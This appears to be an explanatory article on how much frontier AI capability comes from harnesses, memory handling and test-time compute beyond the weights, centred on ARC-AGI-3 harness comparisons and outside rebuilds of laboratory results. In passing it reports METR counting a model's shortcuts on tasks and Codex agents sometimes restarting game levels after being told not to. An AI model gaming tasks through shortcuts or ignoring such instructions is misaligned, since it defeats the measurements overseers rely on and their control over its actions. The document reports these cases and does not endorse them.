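# Do unreleased frontier AI models depend on more than their weights, and how could outsiders tell?

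## What lies beyond the weights

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, which people often treat as the whole model, are the billions of numbers it learns in training. They stay fixed while it answers. A working chat assistant or coding agent also depends on software that feeds the network its input, runs programs for it and controls when it stops, and on an operator who chooses how much computation to spend on an answer.

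Outsiders can change some of these things in a model on public sale and measure the difference. They can't do that with an unreleased model, one that its developer has run and described but that the public cannot use. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such models. Business Today's *Stop training new models* says they are far more capable than their public counterparts, citing Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Even if that is right, the extra capability could come from better weights, longer computation, better memory, many copies working together or an unusual way of running the network, and unnamed sources' comments about risk don't settle which.

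### One question, step by step

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because the company published its weights in August 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how they run. Suppose someone asks the model how many prime numbers lie between 100 and 150.

Software first puts the question into a fixed chat format, with markers for who is speaking. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The network turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers and passes these lists through 36 layers. Each layer is a round of computation with its own weights, and it has two parts. The attention part lets each position draw on earlier positions, so "100" and "150" can affect what happens at the end of the question. The other part processes each position separately. In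 this part, each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. As a result, only about 5.1 billion of the 116.8 billion weights are used to process any one token.

After the last layer, the network gives a score to every entry in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again to get the next one. Every model has a context window, which limits how many tokens it can use in one call, input and output together. The limit for gpt-oss-120b is 131,072 tokens.

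This network runs every token through 36 layers, whether the token is easy or hard, so it has to produce more tokens to use more computation on a hard question. It can do this with a chain of thought, which is text that a model writes before its answer. For the primes, it might check the candidates one at a time for divisors, and each intermediate result becomes input to later passes. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the smaller gpt-oss-20b writes an average of over 20,000 chain-of-thought tokens per problem.

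The model could also write a short program to count the primes, but the network cannot run it. The network can only output text that requests a run, and separate software, called the harness or scaffold, has to carry out the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model then outputs either a final message or a request for a tool. If it outputs a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model outputs a final message.

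One task can take hundreds of these rounds, and each makes the prompt longer, so the harness also has to keep the history within the context window. Codex does this by compaction. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, and the model continues from that list.

The word "harness" has several meanings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns test tasks and grades the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, uses the word for its own execution software. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reports a popular definition in which the harness is everything except the model. The narrower sense, the software around the model, works better for tracing where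 a result came from because it treats the amount of computation separately.

### Five places where capability can come from

The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the field into weights, context and harness, and describes researchers' attention moving through them in that order between 2022 and 2026. A finer division is more useful for working out what someone would get by copying a laboratory's weight file.

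| Source of capability | What it consists of | Would a copied weight file contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers; 60.8 GiB for gpt-oss-120b | Yes |
| Architecture | The plan of computation: how many layers, how they connect, how often each one runs | Partly. The sizes of the tables of numbers give much of it away, but the code that runs them is separate |
| Test-time compute | Computation spent while answering: longer reasoning, repeated attempts, more agents | No |
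| Memory and context handling | The rules for what history goes into the next prompt and how compaction shortens it | No |
| Tools and other agents | Browsers, code execution, further copies of the model that share the work | No |

The weights file may not fully reveal a model's architecture. A looped transformer, for example, passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. The sizes of the weight tables don't necessarily show the number of repetitions, so someone with only the file might run the layers once and get a much weaker model.

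Even when a developer releases a model's weights, users need more than that file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page, users who call the network directly must apply the chat format by hand. The code for browsing and running Python comes separately. In the model card, OpenAI describes correct use of the format as critical to getting the models' best capabilities.

The same weights can score very differently depending on reasoning effort and tools. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, which the user sets with a few words in the prompt. On the 2025 AIME problems, the model scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort without tools, and 72.9% and 97.9% with them. High effort and tools together added 47.5 points, but there is no single correct way to divide that gain, because the two partly substitute for each other and scores near 100% have little room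 to rise. If effort is raised first, reasoning accounts for 42.1 points and tools for 5.4. If tools are added first, they account for 22.5 points and reasoning for 25.0. The gain also depends on the subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, tools added less than one point at high effort.

Making repeated attempts is another way to use test-time compute, and outsiders can easily miss it. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Anthropic calls this measure pass@k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, but in mathematics and programming a machine can often do that.

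Counting lines of code is a poor way to compare the importance of a model with that of the software around it, because the model's weights aren't lines of code and so aren't counted. Semafor's *Research pulls back curtain on Claude* makes this comparison when it quotes a finding that only about 1.6% of the codebase of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is AI decision logic, and takes it as a sign that models matter less and less relative to the infrastructure around them.

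### Three claims that are easy to run together

"It's not just the weights" can mean at least three things:

- The system claim: what surrounds a model adds capability.
- The secrecy claim: laboratories have system designs that the public lacks.
- The dependence claim: unreleased models rely on those designs more than released models do.

The AIME scores and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) support the system claim, but the size of the effect is less certain. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate harnesses with a deliberately simple one, mini-SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The elaborate harnesses' advantage was as large as 13.6 points in one comparison, but it generally shrank as the models got stronger. It was very small for the strongest DeepSeek model tested, though it had not declined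 smoothly across that family. Some of this shrinkage may be a ceiling effect, since the best scores on that test had already passed 80%, as Anthropic notes.

None of this establishes the secrecy claim. Any paying developer can switch on the two settings in OpenAI's experiment. Codex's harness is open source, and Bolin explains that it works with any model served through a compatible interface. Codex's compaction is an intermediate case. It runs on OpenAI's servers and returns an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. Customers can use this item but can't read it, so compaction is proprietary but still available to the public. Only a component unavailable to the public would give an unreleased model an advantage that customers can't buy.

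The dependence claim is the hardest to test, because it compares two differences. Write S(w, h) for the score that weights w get in a surrounding system h. With u for an unreleased model and r for a released one, the claim is that

S(u, laboratory system) − S(u, plain system) > S(r, laboratory system) − S(r, plain system).

That takes four measurements. For the unreleased model, an outsider usually has only one, the score or result that the developer announced. Outsiders can measure the right-hand side of the inequality by experimenting on released models, as far as the laboratory's system is available, but those experiments cannot supply the missing number on the left. If stronger models gain less from their harness, the inequality might even be reversed.

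Developers' descriptions of their unreleased systems also differ on how much those systems depend on beyond the weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* describes a system that worked entirely in natural language, without a code interpreter or other external tools. By contrast, The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that OpenAI stressed the coordination of multiple agents over long periods. Ordinary coding agents already use subagents, as *Harness-Zero* (2026) mentions, so such coordination isn't unique to unreleased models.

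### Why the line between model and harness blurs

The weights and the harness can't be swapped at will, because training adapts the weights to what the harness provides. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a browser and a Python tool, so the ability to call these tools is in the weights, even though the tools themselves are outside. Long reasoning also depends on both, since the operator pays for the extra tokens but the model learned to make good use of them through reinforcement learning.

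Memory is a clearer example, because OpenAI gives opposite advice for two of its models. The gpt-oss model card says developers should delete the reasoning from a model's earlier turns. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, OpenAI recommends keeping that private reasoning available in later steps. It explains that it trains its models this way and summarises the history when it grows too long. A harness that deletes old reasoning therefore follows the instructions for gpt-oss but handicaps GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it hard to say what would count as a neutral "plain system" in the inequality above.

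*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites two results from other groups that support the same conclusion. In one, training with the harness in mind improved agents on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, while agents trained under a minimal harness performed much worse when their tools changed. In the other, researchers ran reinforcement learning on the same model through several existing harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points under Qwen Code, its own harness, and 22.6 under Codex, plausibly because it already fitted Qwen Code and still had most of its learning to do in Codex.

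Capability can also move from the harness into the weights. *Harness-Zero* notes that improvements to a harness stay tied to that harness at deployment, and proposes training them into the model. If a laboratory did this, an outsider might correctly conclude that the released model needs no special harness, but would be wrong to infer that none was used to make it.

### Kinds of unreleased model

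What an outsider can observe depends on why the model is unreleased.

Some unreleased models are still in training. A checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, may differ a good deal from the model the developer eventually sells. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report of a memo about a model codenamed Spud, which had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text. Altman reportedly promised a very strong model within a few weeks. Outsiders had only this second-hand account of his expectations, with no outputs to examine or interface to try.

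A restricted release lets a few people use a model through an interface. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 before its wider release, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports what two outside testers found. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, recorded a score of 68.3% on one expert-level test, against 59.7% for GPT-5.5. It tested a version without guardrails at an unspecified level of reasoning effort, so readers don't know how much test-time compute the model used. Even with access, METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, didn't get a single clear figure. Its estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 if it counted them as successes.

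Laboratories also have internal research systems, which they use for their own work and may never sell in that form. One example is the system behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), in October the public received 722 manuscripts from this system, machine checks of many of the proofs, and OpenAI's statements that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that a result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Outsiders can check the proofs line by line, but a correct proof shows almost nothing about how many attempts, agents or tools the system used, so for that they have to rely on the developer's word.

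A model can move from one of these groups to another. OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with solving ten open problems in August 2026, and by November it was offering customers a later version, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Outsiders can test that product, but they can't rerun the August work because a different version did it.

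## The same model run with different harnesses

Anyone can run a simple experiment on a model that is on sale: give it the same tasks through two different harnesses and compare the scores. If h in S(w, h) now stands for the harness alone, the effect of replacing harness h₁ with harness h₂ is

S(w, h₂) − S(w, h₁).

Comparing harnesses only works if the weights stay fixed, and leaderboard entries often use different models. At the end of 2025, two kinds of entry led on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, one of a series of reasoning tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. One was a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and the other was a refinement system that used Gemini 3 Pro. These entries differ in both model and software, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of either.

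The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, gave a much cleaner comparison. In 2026 OpenAI and ARC Prize each ran a single model with two harnesses that differed little except in what they kept of the model's earlier work.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player sees the grid and takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys, selecting a cell or undoing a move. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten solved completely. When the test was released, the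 best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

The scoring measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the model and people need to finish each level. The model's score for a level is (b/a)², where b is the number of actions taken by a typical person who finishes it and a is the number the model takes. Credit for using fewer actions than people is capped, and a level the model doesn't finish scores zero. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%.

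Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels are weighted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that plays the first three as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it scores 10%. The total score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length or run any tools it has between moves without losing points. The squaring also magnifies improvements. If a new harness let a model finish the same levels with 41% fewer actions, its score would nearly triple. A score of 100% is hard to reach, as OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

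The games come in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls Semi-Private because it has to send them to the companies' servers, and keeps a further 55 for its competition. Scores from before and after 14 April 2026 aren't comparable either. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) explains that ARC Prize changed the human baseline that day from the second-best player to the median one, raised the cap and republished fifteen of the public games.

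### What the generic harness throws away

ARC Prize wanted one harness that would treat every company's model alike, with no tools and no advice about the games. The system prompt in its paper asks the model for its next action and adds: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." From OpenAI's account of how this harness ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a turn goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model a record of the game so far, with the current grid written out as text.
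2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply containing its action and perhaps a brief note.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply and the new grid to the record. It deletes the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

Suppose the model works out over several pages of private reasoning that a block moves only while a certain switch is on, and then replies "right". On the next turn it can see that it pressed right but not why, so it has to work out the game again from the record. Dropping old messages makes this worse. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the record can hold at most 42 grids. After a few dozen moves, the record no longer contains the introductory level.

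OpenAI changed two settings. With retained reasoning, the harness sends the ID of the model's previous response, and OpenAI's servers make the earlier private reasoning available to the model again. With compaction, the servers shorten the history when it grows too long, whereas ARC Prize's harness cuts off the beginning.

As in Codex, customers can't read what compaction preserves. They also can't read retained reasoning. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a Mozilla AI article, points out that customers can't transfer either to another company's model, and that Anthropic and Google encrypt comparable items. Mozilla AI is building a rival way to manage this kind of state, so it has a reason to stress the lock-in, though the technical description doesn't depend on that motive.

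### OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble on ARC-AGI-3 to the harness, although low scores on the test had at first looked like a weakness in the models. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. OpenAI saw that the model dwelt on every action and made little progress.

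In July 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both settings turned on, while it wrote about one sixth as many output tokens. In one game, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first level, Sol solved all six levels.

The drop in tokens rules out the explanation that Sol scored higher by reasoning more. Sol had been using most of its output to work out the same games over and over, and it no longer had to. Of the five sources of capability, the gain came from memory and context handling, while test-time compute went down.

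The size of the gain calls for some caution. OpenAI ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. It compared using neither setting with using both, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also counted the 175,000 limit in tokens instead of characters, although it argues that this makes little difference because its tokeniser gives almost every character of a grid its own token. Because the score squares efficiency, some of the tripling may come from finishing the same levels in fewer moves, but not all of it, since in one game Sol went from finishing at most one level to finishing six.

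### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize ran the experiment independently in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the Semi-Private games with two harnesses. The minimal Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

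| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |

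The Provider Adapter was cheaper in every row, by 34% at maximum effort and by 60% at medium. Runs with it were about 3.66 times faster overall, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. So the pattern from Sol also holds for a stronger model on different games, in a test that the developer didn't run.

With the adapter, the total cost also falls with each increase in reasoning effort. This is probably because the operator pays to process the history again at each move, so a model that reasons more but makes fewer moves can cost less overall. ARC Prize doesn't break the costs down in a way that would confirm this.

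ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation once rather than average several runs, which is understandable at these prices. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every run in the table exceeded that limit. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of Sol's maximum-effort run close to $20,000.

Each game's score lies between 0 and 100%. If luck affects the 55 games independently, a run that averages 62.7% has a standard deviation of at most √(0.627 × 0.373 / 55), or about 6.5 percentage points. The smallest gain in the table, 35.9 points, is more than five times that, so luck in a single run can't plausibly explain it.

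Within the adapter column, though, the table gives no good reason to think that high effort beats maximum effort, because the same calculation allows a standard deviation of almost two points for scores around 98%. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes 99.9%, the highest of six single runs. Researchers with cheaper set-ups can afford to be stricter. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which compares scaffolds on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 106 maze tasks, averages over repeated runs and still warns that the direction of a difference doesn't establish statistical significance.

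### How harness and effort interact

If the harness and the reasoning effort contributed separately, the last column of the table would show roughly the same number in every row. It ranges from 35.9 to 80.5. Adding effort e to the notation, the interaction between no reasoning and maximum reasoning is

[S(w, adapter, max) − S(w, adapter, none)] − [S(w, standard, max) − S(w, standard, none)] = 1.9 − 27.5 = −25.6.

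Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and no reasoning, and 98.6% with the adapter and maximum reasoning. Going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning added 27.5 points with the Standard harness and 1.9 with the adapter. As with gpt-oss-120b on the AIME problems, there is no single way to divide the credit between harness and effort. The harness accounts for 61.5 of the 63.4 points gained if it changes first, and 35.9 if effort changes first.

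TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW concludes that the scaffolding affected the score more than the reasoning setting did.

That is true of these games, but they were nearly too easy for Astra with the adapter, and extra reasoning can't raise a score much when it is already near 100%. The adapter recovered 95% of the points that Astra missed with the Standard harness when it used no reasoning, 98% at low effort and 96% at maximum. The adapter's effect therefore depends heavily on reasoning effort when measured in points, but hardly at all when measured as a share of the missing points. Only tests on harder games could show which description is better.

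With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.7 points higher with no reasoning than with low effort. The gap is a little over twice the largest standard deviation that chance could give such a difference, so it's probably real. ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it did some of the working privately and lost it after every move.

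The adapter also added 61.5 points even with no reasoning. If there was little private reasoning to retain in those runs, most of that gain must have come from the handling of the history, or from something else in the opaque state that OpenAI's servers pass from one request to the next. The 96.7% score is also consistent with the suspicion that Astra runs its layers in a loop, though an ordinary network with a good record of the game might reach it too. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the encrypted items to check.

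### Comparing Sol with Astra

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its own coverage did. Sol got its 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, on the same set of games. The whole difference of 92.1 points then splits into 54.9 for the change of model and 37.2 for the change of harness and effort level:

[S(Astra, standard) − S(Sol, standard)] + [S(Astra, adapter) − S(Astra, standard)] = 54.9 + 37.2.

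Changing the harness first might give a quite different split, but checking this would require Sol's score with the adapter on the Semi-Private games. OpenAI's July test used the public games, so it doesn't provide that score.

It isn't clear which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but in its current policy ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects models to score higher on the Semi-Private set. Sol's scores with the generic harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones, fit the paper better, but two runs of one model aren't enough to settle the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July OpenAI compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, so the two scores come from different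 games as well as different harnesses.

Applied to two models on sale, the dependence claim is that the stronger one depends more on its harness. Whether the results support this depends on how the gain is measured. With both models at maximum effort, and ignoring the difference between the sets, Sol gained 25.0 points and Astra 35.9, which suggests that Astra depends more. Astra also recovered a larger share of the points it was missing, 96% compared with Sol's 29%. But Sol's score grew by a factor of 2.9 and Astra's by only 1.6, which suggests the opposite. A Semi-Private score for Sol would remove the difference between the sets, but the measures could still disagree.

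Some of Astra's lead over Sol with the Standard harness may also come from better use of memory. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were more precise and compact than those of other models. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, in which a single line could record the level, the state of each mechanism and the order of the next moves. A model that writes such notes loses less when the harness deletes its private reasoning. This note-writing skill is in the weights, so Astra's weights provide part of the benefit that Sol gets from the adapter.

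### Does the adapter help, or does the generic harness hinder?

OpenAI and ARC Prize largely agree about the numbers. They disagree about which harness is the proper starting point.

OpenAI said in July that the generic harness had handicapped Sol by deleting reasoning that the model retains in training and in ChatGPT and Codex. It said it had previously traced puzzlingly low scores on another public benchmark to the same cause. It recommends that people comparing models use the same settings as its products.

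ARC Prize gives two main reasons for keeping the Standard harness. First, a minimal interface that is the same for everyone allows fair comparisons between companies. Second, the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should succeed under those conditions, so it wants to test models under them.

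ARC Prize's suspicion of special harnesses comes partly from an early experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize took this as evidence that carefully engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games. It also published a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' recorded moves. That harness doesn't need a capable model, so S(w, h) depends only on h in this case.

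Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they contain no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered it fair to use general settings available to every customer. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder also describes the opposite complaint about parity, that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. By September ARC Prize was reporting results from both harnesses side by side.

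More measurements of the same kind wouldn't settle the remaining disagreement, because the boost from adding the adapter and the handicap from removing it are the same difference, S(w, adapter) − S(w, standard), and every score requires some harness. The test is meant to compare models with people, and that comparison seems to favour OpenAI on the main point, since a human tester remembers what she was thinking one move ago, though she doesn't have a complete record of her thoughts. TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. But it also notes that any developer can call the features involved, so OpenAI sells both the model and those features.

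A further experiment could test gpt-oss-120b on ARC-AGI-3 with and without its old reasoning, which OpenAI tells users to delete. If keeping the reasoning raised this model's score too, retained reasoning would look like a general aid to memory. If it helped only models trained with it, OpenAI's claim of a handicap would be more convincing.

### Smaller effects on other tasks and with other harnesses

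Gains of 36 to 80 points aren't typical. The elaborate coding harnesses in *Beyond the Model* added at most 13.6 points. A plausible reason for the difference is that even a simple coding harness can let the model see its earlier work, and the elaborate ones add tools and instructions to that. ARC Prize's simple harness removed some of that work from the model's view, in games where a player can learn the rules only by remembering what happened.

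Adding parts to a harness does not always help. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, an entrant in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, built an agent called forge around Gemma-4-31B, a model small enough to run locally. The agent could generate several candidate actions, score them and choose one, and an optional prompt favoured safe or reversible moves when the model was unsure. ARC Prize reports that forge took third place in the first round of prizes, and that its best run had all these features turned off.

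Other harnesses have helped on the same games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite parts of their own harness as they play. These agents get many attempts, and the extra test-time compute alone might raise their scores. The experimenters therefore included a version that kept refining its play with a fixed harness. In other versions, the agent could change either its memory alone or its memory, skills, tools and other components. They found clear benefits from letting the harness change on the 25 public games.

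Tools complicate the comparison. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Outside teams have used special harnesses in the same way. Nvidia used one to get Claude Opus 5 through every level.

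Rules unrelated to memory or tools can also affect a score. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes running Codex agents on the public games. A controller normally restarts the level when an agent loses, and the agents are told not to restart it themselves, though they sometimes do. Every restart counts as an action, so the same model could score differently under two harnesses with different rules about who may restart a level and when.

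### What stays hidden when only the harness changes

Experiments of this kind strongly support the system claim for released models. In long games with hidden rules, changing how software outside the weights handles memory shifted the scores of two OpenAI models by tens of points and reduced the computation they used.

It can't show whether a company has a secret design. A customer who switches harnesses changes only the part of the system on the customer's side. Let g stand for everything on the company's side of the interface that customers can't see, such as how the servers run the network, or whether they make several attempts and return the best. The experiment then measures

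S(w, g, h₂) − S(w, g, h₁),

with the same g in both terms. If the hidden part adds a fixed number of points, it cancels. If it makes one harness work better than the other, it changes the result, but an outsider has no way to distinguish that from a property of the weights. ARC Prize acknowledges the difficulty in its paper. It gives models no tools, but they could be using tools of their own behind the interface, which it calls a black box.

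The line between g and h also moves. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas for harnesses to end up behind the companies' interfaces, and it cites chain-of-thought reasoning as a precedent. By its account, this began as an outside wrapper around GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and then reached customers as the model o1. Because o1 already reasons step by step, adding a harness that prompts it to do so might make little difference, and a tester could wrongly conclude that such reasoning hardly matters. A small effect from changing the harness is therefore weak evidence that the weights alone account for the model's performance.

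ARC-AGI-3 is becoming less useful for comparing harnesses on the best models, because their scores are already close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Whichever harness produced those scores, a better one could add very little. Weaker models, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% in October, still have room to improve.

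The public can't run an unreleased model with either harness, but a trusted tester can. ARC Prize published Astra's scores with both harnesses on launch day, so it must have had access to the model beforehand. Its policy is to publish results for unreleased models within 30 days of their public release, but it sets no deadline for models that are never released.

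## Rebuilding a result with public models

Outsiders can't run an unreleased model, but they can try to match its results without it. Suppose a laboratory announces a score from an unreleased model u, and a team elsewhere reaches the same score with a released model r and a harness of its own:

S(r, outsiders' harness) ≥ S(u, laboratory system).

If outsiders match a laboratory's score with public models, the score didn't require secret weights or the laboratory's harness. But the rebuild doesn't show how the laboratory got its score. The laboratory may have run much better weights in a plain harness, while the outsiders made up for weaker weights with more elaborate software and more computation. A failed rebuild is also weak evidence, because the team may have lacked a good idea or enough money.

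Rebuilds are most convincing when they use a model with public weights, because outsiders can then run the whole system on their own machines. A commercial model's server side stays hidden, so a rebuild that uses one can show at most that the result required nothing beyond what was on sale.

Five systems from 2025 and 2026 suggest how far commercial models can get in a new harness. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, worked on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for which OpenAI had announced a gold-medal result from an unreleased model. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, built a system for puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe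 a Google system that the research group Epoch AI tested on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Two systems built on Claude Opus 5 achieved near-perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, one from NVIDIA and the other described in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Builder | Base model | Harness | Baseline | Result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
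| Huang and Yang | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Solver and checker in a loop | 31.6%, best of 32 attempts | 5 of 6 Olympiad problems | None reported for these proofs |
| Land | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to 29 candidate answers and three judges | 52.9%, GPT-5.2 alone | 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, on hidden tasks |
| Zheng and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with some calls to Gemini Deep Think | A hierarchy of agents with reviewers | 19%, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, on hidden problems |
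| Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5 | Searchable game log, shell and scripts | 40.68% | 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 | None named |
| NVIDIA | Claude Opus 5 | Coding agent with lasting memory and a supervisor | 40.68% | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Official scorecard, public games |

According to Zheng and colleagues, Google's system runs on standard commercial models without special training, so another team could in principle build something similar. Google also makes the model, however, so the system isn't a rebuild by outsiders.

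### Many attempts and a fallible checker

The simplest way to get more from a released model is to let it try many times. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, 32 independent tries give it a chance of about 81% of solving it at least once (1 − (1 − 0.05)^32 ≈ 0.81).

Someone or something then has to recognise the right answer. A game signals when the player finishes a level, and tests can show that a program works. A proof in ordinary English has no such signal, so the harness needs a checker, which is often the same model with a different prompt.

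Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The checker accepts 45 of the right ones and about 48 of the wrong ones, so only about 49% of the answers it accepts are right:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49.

If the harness makes up to 32 tries and submits the first answer the checker accepts, it gets about 46% of problems right. That is far more than the 5% from a single try, but well short of 81%.

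Checking each answer several times can help. Huang and Yang accept a solution only if it passes the checker five times. If the five verdicts were independent, a right answer would pass 59% of the time and a wrong one about three times in ten million, so almost every accepted answer would be right. But a model that misses an error once may well miss it again. If 2.5% of wrong answers contain errors the checker always misses, only about 55% of accepted answers would be right, even after five checks.

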